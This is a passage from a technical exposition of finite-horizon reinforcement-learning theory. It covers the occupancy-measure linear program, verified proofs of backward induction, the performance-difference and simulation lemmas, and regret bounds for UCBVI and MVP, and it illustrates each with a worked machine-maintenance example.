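The proof encodes the run of an arbitrary exponential-time computation in the values of a decision process. Balaji and colleagues also explain why two natural shortcuts fail. Keeping only the current values does not save enough memory, because a value that halves at every step needs one more binary digit each time, and the numbers become too long. Some problems have a best policy with a short description, such as "spare until three steps remain, then run", but a general method based on such descriptions would contradict what most theorists believe about memory and time.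 Neither obstacle matters when planning for a few thousand steps with rounded numbers.

Hidden states make the computation hard at much shorter horizons. Suppose the operator cannot see the wear inside the machine and has only a warning light. With two actions and two readings of the light, there are $4^{19}$, or about 275 billion, possible records of actions and readings by step 20, and the best action may differ between them. Backward induction still works if the state is replaced by a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the record, but the number of beliefs can grow just as fast. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in the same paper that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even for horizons of polynomial length, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists expect that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm,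 but this is unproven.

### The linear program

Occupancy measures give a second way to find the best policy. Treat the $HSA$ numbers $d_h(s,a)$ as unknowns and solve

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a)$$

subject to, for all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\sum_a d_1(s,a) = \rho(s), \qquad \sum_a d_{h+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, d_h(s,a) \quad (h = 1, \dots, H-1).$$

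The objective is the expected return. The constraints require that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so standard software can solve the problem.

Every policy's occupancies satisfy the constraints. Conversely, any solution $d$ yields a policy,

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{d_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_h(s,a')},$$

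with an arbitrary choice where the denominator is zero. The occupancies of this policy are exactly $d$. They agree at step 1 because both start from $\rho$, and if they agree at step $h$, the second constraint makes them agree at step $h+1$. The maximum is therefore $V_1^{*}(\rho)$.

Let $x_h$ be the probability that the machine works at step $h$ and the operator runs it, and $y_h$ the probability that it works and the operator spares it. The program maximises $\sum_h (x_h + 0.6\,y_h)$ subject to $x_1 + y_1 = 1$ and $x_{h+1} + y_{h+1} = 0.8\,x_h + y_h$. The solution is $y_1 = y_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 1$, $x_4 = 0.8$ and $x_5 = 0.64$. The other unknowns are zero, and the objective is again 3.64.

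Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to minimise $\sum_s \rho(s) V_1(s)$ subject to $V_{H+1} = 0$ and

$$V_h(s) \ge r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') \quad \text{for every } h, s, a.$$

The same induction as before shows that any table of numbers that meets these inequalities is an upper bound on the value of any policy. If a proposed policy's value equals this bound, the policy is optimal. An auditor can therefore check that a policy is optimal without trusting the program that produced it.

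Without further constraints, backward induction is simpler and usually faster than the linear program. But the linear program can also handle limits on totals over the episode. For example, the probability of breaking the machine is $0.2\sum_h x_h$, so capping it adds only one linear inequality (discussed in the section on safety limits).

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that uses a small trusted core, called the kernel, to check every inference in a mathematical proof. Researchers have used several proof assistants to check backward induction.

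*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) gives the most complete result for the finite-horizon model, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It proves that backward induction computes the highest value over all policies, including those that randomise or use the whole history. It also proves that the maximising actions form an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and step. The model has the same rewards and transition probabilities at every step, plus a terminal reward. A process whose rewards or transition probabilities vary by step fits the model if the step number is added to the state.

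They also extracted a working program from the verified algorithm and ran it on 47 instances from a 2018 planning competition, with a horizon of 50 and a four-hour limit for each instance. It solved 27 with exact fractions and 40 with floating-point arithmetic, close to the 42 solved by PRISM, an established but unverified tool. The formal guarantee covers only the version with fractions, since rounding errors can build up in the other, and it doesn't cover the code that reads the problem from a file. The fractions slow the program because they get longer with each step, the growth in digits that Balaji and colleagues describe.

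An earlier result, checked in the proof assistant Coq, is narrower. In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) verified that applying the optimality equation to the best values for $n$ steps gives the best values for $n+1$ steps, without assuming that the policy is stationary. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz point out that this work considers only deterministic decision rules, so it does not prove that randomised rules can do no better.

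Work on this theorem is less advanced in Lean, a third proof assistant. UNH's *Formalization of Basic Dynamic Programming* (2026) gives a written proof that starts with history-dependent policies, as above, but some justifications are still marked with question marks. Reservoir's page *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* lists results on probability, risk and histories, some with incomplete proofs, but no finite-horizon optimality theorem. *TorchLean* (2026) contains checked proofs about the Bellman equations for the discounted, infinite-horizon case.

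A proof assistant's kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, but human experts still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended, as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) notes. For example, *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions* (Botta, Jansson and Ionescu, 2016) gave a computer-checked proof for a general version of backward induction, in which the user chooses how to combine uncertain outcomes into one number. *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction* (Brede and Botta, 2020) later observed that the proof measured success by a value function that was part of the algorithm. For some ways of combining outcomes, that function differs from the total reward over whole episodes.

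They proved the algorithm correct under three conditions. Roughly, a guaranteed outcome must keep its own value, combining outcomes in stages must give the same answer as combining them all at once, and adding a fixed reward to every outcome must add the same amount to the result. Expected values and worst cases meet these conditions. Medians do not, because the median of several medians need not be the overall median, so an operator who wants the best median return cannot put medians into the recursion. Worst-case backward induction gives a policy that spares the machine for four steps and runs it on the fifth. This policy earns exactly 3.4 in every episode and breaks the machine in 20% of them.

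## How errors at single steps add up over an episode

Backward induction finds the best policy for the transition probabilities it uses, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the planner in the machine example uses a probability of 0.1 that running the machine breaks it, when the true probability is 0.2. At the lower probability, running beats sparing whenever expected later earnings are below 4, instead of 2. Expected later earnings never reach 4 in a five-step episode, so the planner runs the machine at every step and predicts a return of 4.0951. This policy actually earns 3.3616 on average, while the best policy earns 3.64.

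The planner's return is therefore 0.7335 below the forecast and 0.2784 below the optimum. Two identities split these shortfalls into contributions from single steps, and most guarantees for learned policies rest on one or both of them.

### The performance-difference lemma

The advantage $A_h^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) - V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ at step $h$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

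$$V_1^{\pi'}(\rho) - V_1^{\pi}(\rho) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi'}(s,a)\, A_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The identity combines the advantages of one policy with the occupancies of the other. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it for discounted processes in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Barua and Khodadadian (2026) state the fixed-horizon version, which holds from any step, in *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*.

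To prove it, follow an episode of $\pi'$ and write down the value that $\pi$ would have at each state along the way. The changes in this value telescope:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big( V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s_{h+1}) - V_h^{\pi}(s_h) \big) = -V_1^{\pi}(s_1),$$

because $V_{H+1}^{\pi} = 0$. Adding the rewards of the episode to both sides and taking expectations under $\pi'$ gives

$$V_1^{\pi'}(\rho) - V_1^{\pi}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big( V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s_{h+1}) + r_h(s_h,a_h) - V_h^{\pi}(s_h) \big) \Big].$$

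Averaging over the next state turns the first two terms into $Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)$, so each bracket becomes an advantage.

In the machine example, let $\pi$ be the best policy and $\pi'$ the planner's. At step 1, running the machine is worth 3.432 and sparing it is worth 3.64, so running loses 0.208. At step 2, running loses $3.04 - 2.952 = 0.088$, but the planner's machine still works in only 80% of episodes, so this step adds 0.070 to the total. From step 3 on, the best policy also runs the machine, so the planner loses nothing more. The total loss is $0.208 + 0.070 = 0.278$.

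Foster and Rakhlin (2023) prove the lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* by changing one policy into the other a step at a time. In the example, the best policy earns 3.64. Running at step 1 and then following the best policy earns 3.432, and running at steps 1 and 2 before following it earns 3.3616, which already equals the value of the planner's policy. The two drops are the two terms of the sum.

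Swapping the roles of the policies gives the same total from different terms. Sparing gains 0.190 at step 1 and 0.088 at step 2, measured by the planner's values. The best policy always reaches both steps with a working machine, so both gains have weight 1 and add up to 0.278.

### The simulation lemma

The other identity compares the same policy in two processes, the real one and a model with transition probabilities $\hat P_h$ and rewards $\hat r_h$. Let $\hat V_h^{\pi}$ be the value of $\pi$ in the model, and define the one-step error

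$$e_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) - \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \big( P_h(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) \big)\, \hat V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s').$$

Then

$$V_1^{\pi}(\rho) - \hat V_1^{\pi}(\rho) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\, e_h(s,a),$$

where the occupancies come from the real process. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give this form.

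For the proof, let $D_h(s) = V_h^{\pi}(s) - \hat V_h^{\pi}(s)$ and subtract the model's Bellman equation from the real one:

$$D_h(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s) \Big[ e_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, D_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

If we substitute the same equation for $D_{h+1}$, then for $D_{h+2}$, and so on until $D_{H+1} = 0$, only the errors remain, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it. The equation for $D_h$ is a Bellman equation with $e_h$ in place of the reward, so the error in a forecast made at step $h$ is the expected sum of the prediction errors from that step to the end of the episode.

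The planner uses the correct rewards but overestimates the machine's chance of surviving each run by 0.1. Each step adds an error of 0.1 times the chance that the machine still works, times the value the planner expects from a working machine at the next step.

| Step | True chance of still working | Predicted value at the next step | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.439 | 0.3439 |
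| 2 | 0.8 | 2.71 | 0.2168 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 0.1216 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 1 | 0.0512 |
| 5 | 0.4096 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.7335 |

Nearly half the gap comes from the first step, where an error can affect the most future reward. The error at the last step adds nothing to the gap, because no reward follows.

Foster and Rakhlin give the reverse version, which takes occupancies from the model and values from the real process. For the machine, its terms are 0.2952, 0.2196, 0.1458 and 0.0729, which have the same sum. The version in the table is easier to use for a check because a tester can run the policy in the real process, compare the observed next states with the model's predictions, and weight the differences by values the model already supplies.

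The lemma works for costs as well as rewards, as *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) explains. Under the planner's model, the machine breaks in $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$ of episodes, but the true figure is $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$. If the "return" is 1 when the episode ends with a broken machine and 0 otherwise, the five steps contribute 6.6, 5.8, 5.2, 4.6 and 4.1 percentage points to the gap. The last step therefore contributes about 60% as much as the first, so a model that is accurate enough near the deadline to forecast reward can still be badly wrong about harm.

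Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the simulation lemma to work out how often a learner must try an action before its estimates are good enough for planning. They proved their version, a bound, by comparing the probabilities of whole paths. They set aside the paths that contain a very unlikely transition and showed that errors on the remaining paths compound slowly.

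This argument requires far more accuracy than the step-by-step identity. For a process with two states and five steps, forecasting the average reward per step to within 0.1 would require transition probabilities accurate to about 0.0001, ignoring constant factors, compared with 0.05 under the identity.

### How the total grows with the horizon

Let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. For the machine it is 0.1. Moving a probability of $\varepsilon$ from one set of states to another changes the expected next value by at most $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values. With rewards between 0 and 1, that difference is at most $H-h$ after step $h$. If the model's rewards are exact,

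$$\big| V_1^{\pi}(\rho) - \hat V_1^{\pi}(\rho) \big| \le \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-h) = \varepsilon\, \frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other comes from the number of rewards each error can affect. An error of up to $\varepsilon_r$ in a step's predicted reward affects only that step, so these errors add at most $H\varepsilon_r$ over the episode.

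For the machine the bound is 1.0, against an actual gap of 0.7335. With three or more steps it is never quite attained, because it charges the full error at every step, even though a machine that has already broken cannot break again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much probability the two processes still share after each step. With exact rewards, their finite-horizon bound is

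$$\big| V_1^{\pi}(\rho) - \hat V_1^{\pi}(\rho) \big| \le H - \frac{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $H = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.9049. A planner who thinks the machine never breaks, when each run breaks it with probability 0.1, makes an error of exactly this size. Lobel and Parr use the same construction, with one rewarding state and one worthless state, to prove that no smaller bound can hold in the discounted case.

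How much the sharper bound helps depends on $\varepsilon H$. In a 200-step task with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the quadratic bound is 1.99 and the sharper one is 1.98, so the sharper bound also grows roughly with $H^2$ when $\varepsilon H$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the quadratic bound is 1,990, almost ten times the highest possible return, and the sharper one is 190, which is still too large to be useful.

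Quadratic growth also requires lasting damage. If a mechanic repaired the machine after one idle step, a working machine would be worth at most 1 more than a broken one, and the planner's error would reduce the reward by at most 0.1 per step. The bound is also linear if the total reward for an episode is at most 1, the convention Foster and Rakhlin use.

Total variation is a poor measure of model error for machines that move smoothly. If a model places a robot's arm even a millimetre from its true position, the distance takes its maximum value of 1, because the predicted and actual next states differ. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures how far apart the real and predicted states drift, for deterministic motion and discounted rewards. Its bound uses a factor $L$ that limits how much a small difference between two states can grow in one step under the policy. After $t$ steps,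 the drift is at most the one-step error times $1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1}$. With $L = 0.5$, it never exceeds twice the one-step error, but with $L = 1.1$, it can be more than 1,100 times as large after 50 steps.

Forecast errors cause a loss only when they change the ranking of policies. Lobel and Parr show that planning in a wrong model loses at most twice the largest forecast error. The machine's planner has a forecast error of 0.7335 but loses only 0.2784, far below that bound, partly because the model also overrates the best policy, valuing it at 3.91 instead of 3.64.

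Many learners estimate action values directly instead of building a model. Suppose every estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q_h^{*}(s,a)$, and let the greedy policy take the action $\hat a$ with the highest estimate. If $a^{*}$ is the best action, then

$$Q_h^{*}(s,a^{*}) \le \hat Q_h(s,a^{*}) + \varepsilon \le \hat Q_h(s,\hat a) + \varepsilon \le Q_h^{*}(s,\hat a) + 2\varepsilon.$$

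The greedy action therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ at each step, so by the performance-difference lemma the policy loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ over the episode. The discounted bound that Kakade and Langford quote, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, has the same form, with the effective horizon in place of $H$.

The bound is tight when the learner can repeat the same mistake at every step. For example, a process may have one state and two actions, one of which always gives $2\varepsilon$ less reward than the other. If the estimates lie halfway between the two true values, both are off by $\varepsilon$ and the actions tie. A learner that always picks the worse action when they tie loses exactly $2H\varepsilon$.

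This bound grows with $H$ and not $H^2$ because an error in an action value already includes all later consequences. Converting a transition error into a value error and then applying the greedy bound counts those consequences again, which gives a bound on the loss of order $H^3\varepsilon$. Comparing the policies directly through the simulation lemma gives $H^2\varepsilon$.

### Whose states the error is measured on

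The bounds above assume that the error is small everywhere. Training cannot guarantee this, since it reduces the average error over the states and actions in the data, but the simulation lemma depends on the average error over the states and actions that the new policy visits.

Suppose the planner learned its model of the machine from records in which operators ran it at random 2% of the time and otherwise spared it. The model is exact for sparing and off by 0.1 for running, so its average error per recorded step is about 0.002. Over the episodes of a policy that always runs the machine, the same model's average error per step is 0.067, more than thirty times as large, because the errors for running get more weight in the average.

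A ratio of occupancies limits how bad this can get. If $e_h$ now stands for any non-negative measure of error and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the frequency of each state and action in the data, then

$$\sum_{h,s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\, e_h(s,a) \le C \sum_{h,s,a} \mu_h(s,a)\, e_h(s,a), \qquad C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

In the example, $C = 50$ because the new policy always runs the machine at step 1 and the operators did so once in 50 episodes. If they had never run it, $C$ would be infinite, and no number of records could correct the model. Steier measures coverage with such a ratio, called the concentrability coefficient. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version of the simulation lemma, in which the forecast error has one term for the model's error on the training data and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that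 collected that data. The same weighting also determines how far a learner's imitation errors compound, which the section on recorded data covers.

Learners without a model face the same issue, as the performance-difference lemma shows. Kakade and Langford call it a "measure mismatch". A learner that improves its policy from its own experience estimates advantages at the states it visits now, but its distance from the optimum depends on advantages at the states the best policy would visit.

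The difference is extreme in Foster and Rakhlin's "combination lock". At each of $H$ steps, one of two actions moves the agent along a chain and the other makes the reward unreachable. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the end. With $H = 20$, an agent that picks actions at random has a value of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. At step $h$ of the chain, the correct action has an advantage of $2^{-(21-h)}$, which is tiny at the start and 1/2 at the end. These advantages add up to nearly 1 under the best policy's occupancies, but only to $20 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.00002, under the agent's own, which makes it seem that there is almost nothing to gain.

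Kakade and Langford start training episodes from a wide spread of states. If the learner starts equally often at each of the 20 positions in the chain, the largest ratio between the best policy's state probabilities and those in training falls from more than 500,000 to at most 20. This requires a simulator or a laboratory in which the experimenter can set the state. They also change the policy gradually, by following the new rule with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old one otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and five steps, the learner never follows the new rule in 95% of episodes, so it still visits nearly the same states and its measured advantages are still reliable.

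Foster and Rakhlin show that if every estimated action value is at least as high as the true optimal one, the greedy policy's loss depends only on errors at the states it visits. Learners can use exploration bonuses, which the next section explains, to arrange this.

### Simulators built with the policy in mind

Optimisation makes the mismatch worse because it favours policies whose value the model overestimates. A policy here fixes in advance whether to run or spare the machine at each of the five steps if it is still working, which gives 32 policies. The planner chose to always run the machine, and that is the policy whose value its model overestimates most.

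Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average predictive accuracy is therefore the wrong goal for a simulator. A model can be 99% accurate and still fail on one crucial transition, which a trained policy then learns to visit repeatedly. They propose to choose the model by solving

$$\min_{\hat P}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big| V^{\pi} - \hat V^{\pi} \big|.$$

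An adversary looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and the designer adjusts the simulator to reduce that worst error.

Searching over all policies this way is hard, so Dann and colleagues introduce a critic, a function that measures the simulator's error on single transitions. They prove that finding the worst policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the one-step error measured by the critic. This matches the reading of the simulation lemma given above, with prediction errors as rewards, and a designer can use standard algorithms to search for the simulator's weak points. The solution also shows where to collect more data, and they prove that alternating between data collection and retraining converges.

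The theory covers discounted processes. In experiments on continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions relevant to the policy. Policies trained entirely in the resulting simulators performed close to optimally in the real environment.

The paper also compares several standards for a good simulator. Matching whole trajectories is the most demanding, and it wastes effort on irrelevant detail, such as static on a background television. Matching only the optimal value is too weak, since two processes can have the same optimal value but entirely different good policies. For practical use, Dann and colleagues favour one-step accuracy, with more weight on the states that relevant policies visit and on the errors that affect value most.

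In the machine example, this would mean collecting more records of running the machine and fewer of sparing it. The planner would learn the true breakage rate sooner, but only by breaking more machines. When the transitions where simulator errors matter most are also dangerous, correcting those errors requires either risky experiments or another source of data about those transitions.

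## Learning by trial and error: regret and sample-size guarantees

A trial-and-error learner has to collect its own data on the actions it has the least information about. It is given the states, actions, horizon and, in most of the theory, the rewards, but not the transition probabilities $P_h$. It acts for $K$ episodes and can change its policy after each one. The goal is to keep its total regret small.

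A learner that always plans with its current estimates can repeat a mistake forever. Suppose it estimates a separate breakage rate for each step of the machine example, and the machine breaks the first time the learner runs it at step 4. The estimated rate at that step is now 100%, so running looks worth 1 and sparing 1.6. The learner then always spares the machine at step 4 and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. One learner in five makes this mistake and loses 0.2 in every later episode that reaches step 4 with a working machine. Occasional random actions would solve this problem, but not the 20-step combination lock, where an agent acting at random needs about a million episodes to see the reward once.

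### The UCBVI algorithm

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proposed UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which runs backward induction on an estimated model and adds an artificial reward for actions with little data. The original algorithm pools data from all steps. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) describes the version below, which keeps separate estimates for each step.

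The learner starts by counting. Let $N_h^k(s,a)$ be the number of times it took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ before episode $k$, and let $N_h^k(s,a,s')$ be the number of those times that led to state $s'$. The estimated transition probabilities are

$$\hat P_h^k(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N_h^k(s,a,s')}{N_h^k(s,a)},$$

or $1/S$ for every next state if the learner has never tried the action there.

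The exploration bonus is larger for actions with fewer tries. Its simplest form is

$$b_h^k(s,a) = c\,H\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{N_h^k(s,a)}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\ell$ is the logarithm of a product such as $SAHK/\delta$. An average of $N$ independent values between 0 and $H$ is typically off by at most about $H/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus covers the likely error in the estimated value of the next state. The bonus for an untried action is infinite.

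The learner then applies backward induction to the estimated model with the bonuses added to the rewards. Starting from $\bar V_{H+1}^k = 0$, it computes

$$\bar Q_h^k(s,a) = \min\Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h^k(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V_{h+1}^k(s') + b_h^k(s,a),\; H-h+1 \Big\}, \qquad \bar V_h^k(s) = \max_a \bar Q_h^k(s,a).$$

The cap $H-h+1$ is the most reward any policy can collect from step $h$ onward. During episode $k$, the learner takes the action with the highest $\bar Q_h^k$ in each state, records the outcomes, and starts the next episode with the updated counts.

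Suppose that, for the machine, $c = \ell = 1$, the estimates happen to be exact, and the learner knows that a broken machine earns nothing. After 25 tries of each action at step 4, the bonus is 1. With the bonus, running is valued at 2.8 and sparing at 2.6, but the cap lowers both to 2, so the two actions tie. After 10,000 tries of each, the bonus is 0.05, and running is valued at 1.85 and sparing at 1.65, so the learner chooses running. The published constants are much larger. With $K = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the simpler of the two bonuses that Azar and colleagues propose stays above 5, the highest possible return, until the learner has tried an action in a given state about 16,600 times.

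Other algorithms keep a set of plausible models and plan in the most favourable one. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) shows that, for a broad class of such sets, this is equivalent to planning with bonuses. The paper optimises over the model as well as the policy in the linear program for occupancy measures. The dual of this program is a backward induction with bonuses whose size depends on the shape of the set.

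### Why optimism limits regret

The bonuses are chosen so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate $\bar V_h^k$ is at least as high as the true optimal value $V_h^{*}$. The proof is another backward induction. Both are zero at step $H+1$. If the claim holds at step $h+1$, then before the cap

$$\bar Q_h^k(s,a) \ge r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h^k(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^{*}(s') + b_h^k(s,a) \ge Q_h^{*}(s,a),$$

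because the bonus covers the error from using $\hat P$ in place of $P$. The cap cannot break the inequality, since $Q_h^{*}$ never exceeds $H-h+1$.

The regret in episode $k$ is therefore at most $\bar V_1^k(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)$, the amount by which the learner overrates the policy it is about to follow. By the simulation lemma, this forecast error is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( b_h^k(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{s'} \big(\hat P_h^k - P_h\big)(s' \mid s_h,a_h)\, \bar V_{h+1}^k(s') \Big)\Big].$$

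The inner sum is roughly the size of another bonus, so the learner loses at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the episode. It can lose a lot only where bonuses are large, and each visit there shrinks them.

Summing the bonuses gives the regret rate. Over $N$ visits to one state and action at one step, the terms $1/\sqrt{n}$ sum to at most $2\sqrt{N}$. There are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, which together receive $KH$ visits. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, at $K/(SA)$ each, which gives a sum of order $SAH\sqrt{K/(SA)} = H\sqrt{SAK}$. Multiplying by the factor $H$ in the bonus gives regret of order $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$, up to logarithms.

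The argument is loose where it claims that the inner sum is about the size of a bonus. The values $\bar V_{h+1}^k$ and the estimates $\hat P_h^k$ come from overlapping data, so ordinary sampling theory does not apply to their product. Azar and colleagues replace $\bar V_{h+1}^k$ with the fixed function $V_{h+1}^{*}$ and bound the remainder separately. They then need an accurate estimate of only the expected next value, whereas earlier proofs needed accurate estimates of all $S$ transition probabilities. For large $K$, this reduces the regret's dependence on the number of states from $S$ to $\sqrt{S}$.

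### Bonuses based on variance

The simple bonus allows for a next-state value anywhere between 0 and $H$. Azar and colleagues also propose a bonus based on the estimated variance of that value. Chen and colleagues use a simplified form, which up to constants is

$$b_h^k(s,a) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ell\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_h^k}(\bar V_{h+1}^k)}{N_h^k(s,a)}} + \frac{H\ell}{N_h^k(s,a)}.$$

This helps because the variances cannot be large at every step. For a deterministic policy $\pi$ and a fixed starting state,

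$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{Var}_{P_h}(V_{h+1}^{\pi})\Big] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big) \le H^2.$$

Each transition raises or lowers the expected return by an amount that averages zero given the past. These changes add up to the difference between the actual return and its expectation, and because they are uncorrelated, the variance of the return is the sum of their variances. Under the best policy for the machine, chance affects later reward only at steps 3 and 4. Step 3 contributes $0.16 \times 1.8^2 = 0.518$ and step 4 contributes $0.8 \times 0.16 = 0.128$, so the variance of the return is 0.646. The simple bonus is in effect sized for a variance of 25 at each of the five steps, or 125 in total.

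By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the bonuses is at most the square root of the product of two sums, one of the variances and one of the terms $1/N$. Over $K$ episodes, the first sum is about $KH^2$ and the second about $SAH$, ignoring logarithms. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, which saves a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

### The lower bound and its notation

No algorithm can improve on a regret of $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ by more than a constant factor across all time-inhomogeneous processes. Zamir and colleagues credit this lower bound to a 2021 paper by Domingues and colleagues.

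A rough argument shows where the powers come from. In one example, an agent can wait for up to half the episode before it enters one of $S$ rooms and presses one of $A$ buttons. The button leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the end or to a state that gives no reward. For one combination of room, button and step, the probability of reaching the rewarding state is higher by $\Delta$, which adds about $H\Delta$ to the expected reward. Detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries per combination, there are about $SAH$ combinations, and each episode allows one try. If $\Delta = \sqrt{SAH/K}$, the agent cannot reliably find the better combination in $K$ episodes, so it loses about $H\Delta$ in most of them. The total regret is about $KH\sqrt{SAH/K} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

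If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, there are only $SA$ state-action pairs to test, and the same argument gives $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$. Many papers count total steps, $T = KH$, instead of episodes, so the same limit appears in several forms.

| Process | In episodes $K$ | In steps $T = KH$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time-homogeneous | $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Time-inhomogeneous | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ |

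Azar and colleagues give the lower bound as $\sqrt{HSAT}$, while Neu and Pike-Burke give it as $H\sqrt{SAT}$. Both are correct. The extra $\sqrt{H}$ comes from having separate transition probabilities at each step, as a footnote in the later paper explains. Comparing two regret bounds therefore requires checking what each paper counts and whether its process is homogeneous. For a 200-step task, a mistake about either changes the bound by a factor of about 14.

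### From UCBVI to bounds for every sample size

For time-inhomogeneous processes, Chen and colleagues give the regret of UCBVI as $\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3$, up to logarithms. The second term comes from the remainder in the proof, and it is smaller than the first only when the number of episodes $K$ exceeds about $S^3AH^3$, which researchers call the burn-in. For the hospital robot with 500 states, 4 actions and 200 steps, the burn-in is $4 \times 10^{15}$ episodes.

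In 2018 Jin and colleagues analysed a method that needs no model. Q-learning with bonuses stores one estimate for each state, action and step, and after each visit moves it towards a new target:

$$\bar Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_n)\,\bar Q_h(s,a) + \eta_n\big( r_h(s,a) + \bar V_{h+1}(s') + b_n \big), \qquad \eta_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n},$$

where $n$ counts the visits so far. A plain average would use $\eta_n = 1/n$, which gives the poor early estimates of $\bar V_{h+1}$ as much weight as later ones. The larger rate favours recent visits. It also keeps the total influence of any one error on later updates to a factor of $1 + 1/H$ per step, which grows to less than 3 over a whole episode.

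The robot would store 400,000 numbers this way, compared with up to 200 million for a full model. The drawback is regret of order $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$, or $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$ with variance-based bonuses and enough episodes. Later variants reach $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, but only after a very long burn-in.

The MVP (monotonic value propagation) algorithm removed the burn-in. It resembles UCBVI, but it updates its model only when the number of visits to some state and action at some step reaches a power of two. Once the visit counts are fixed, the estimates for step $h$ depend only on data from step $h$, and the values for step $h+1$ depend only on data from later steps, so the two are independent and ordinary sampling theory applies. The counts are random, so the proof has to cover every pattern they could form. If the model were updated after every episode, the number of patterns would grow exponentially with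 $K$, but the doubling rule reduces it enough for the proof to work.

In work published in 2024 and 2025, Zhang and colleagues proved that MVP's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for every $K$, up to logarithmic factors. For the robot, this bound is smaller than the trivial limit $HK$ once $K$ exceeds about $SAH = 400{,}000$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Because MVP updates its policy less often, there are also fewer policies to approve. In the machine example, it would use at most about 320 policies over 50,000 episodes, while UCBVI may change its policy after every episode.

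Chen and colleagues note that nobody has shown that UCBVI needs its burn-in, and the requirement may come from a weakness in the proof. They add that no optimal bound without burn-in is known for time-homogeneous processes, even though these have fewer unknowns.

### The 2026 result without logarithms

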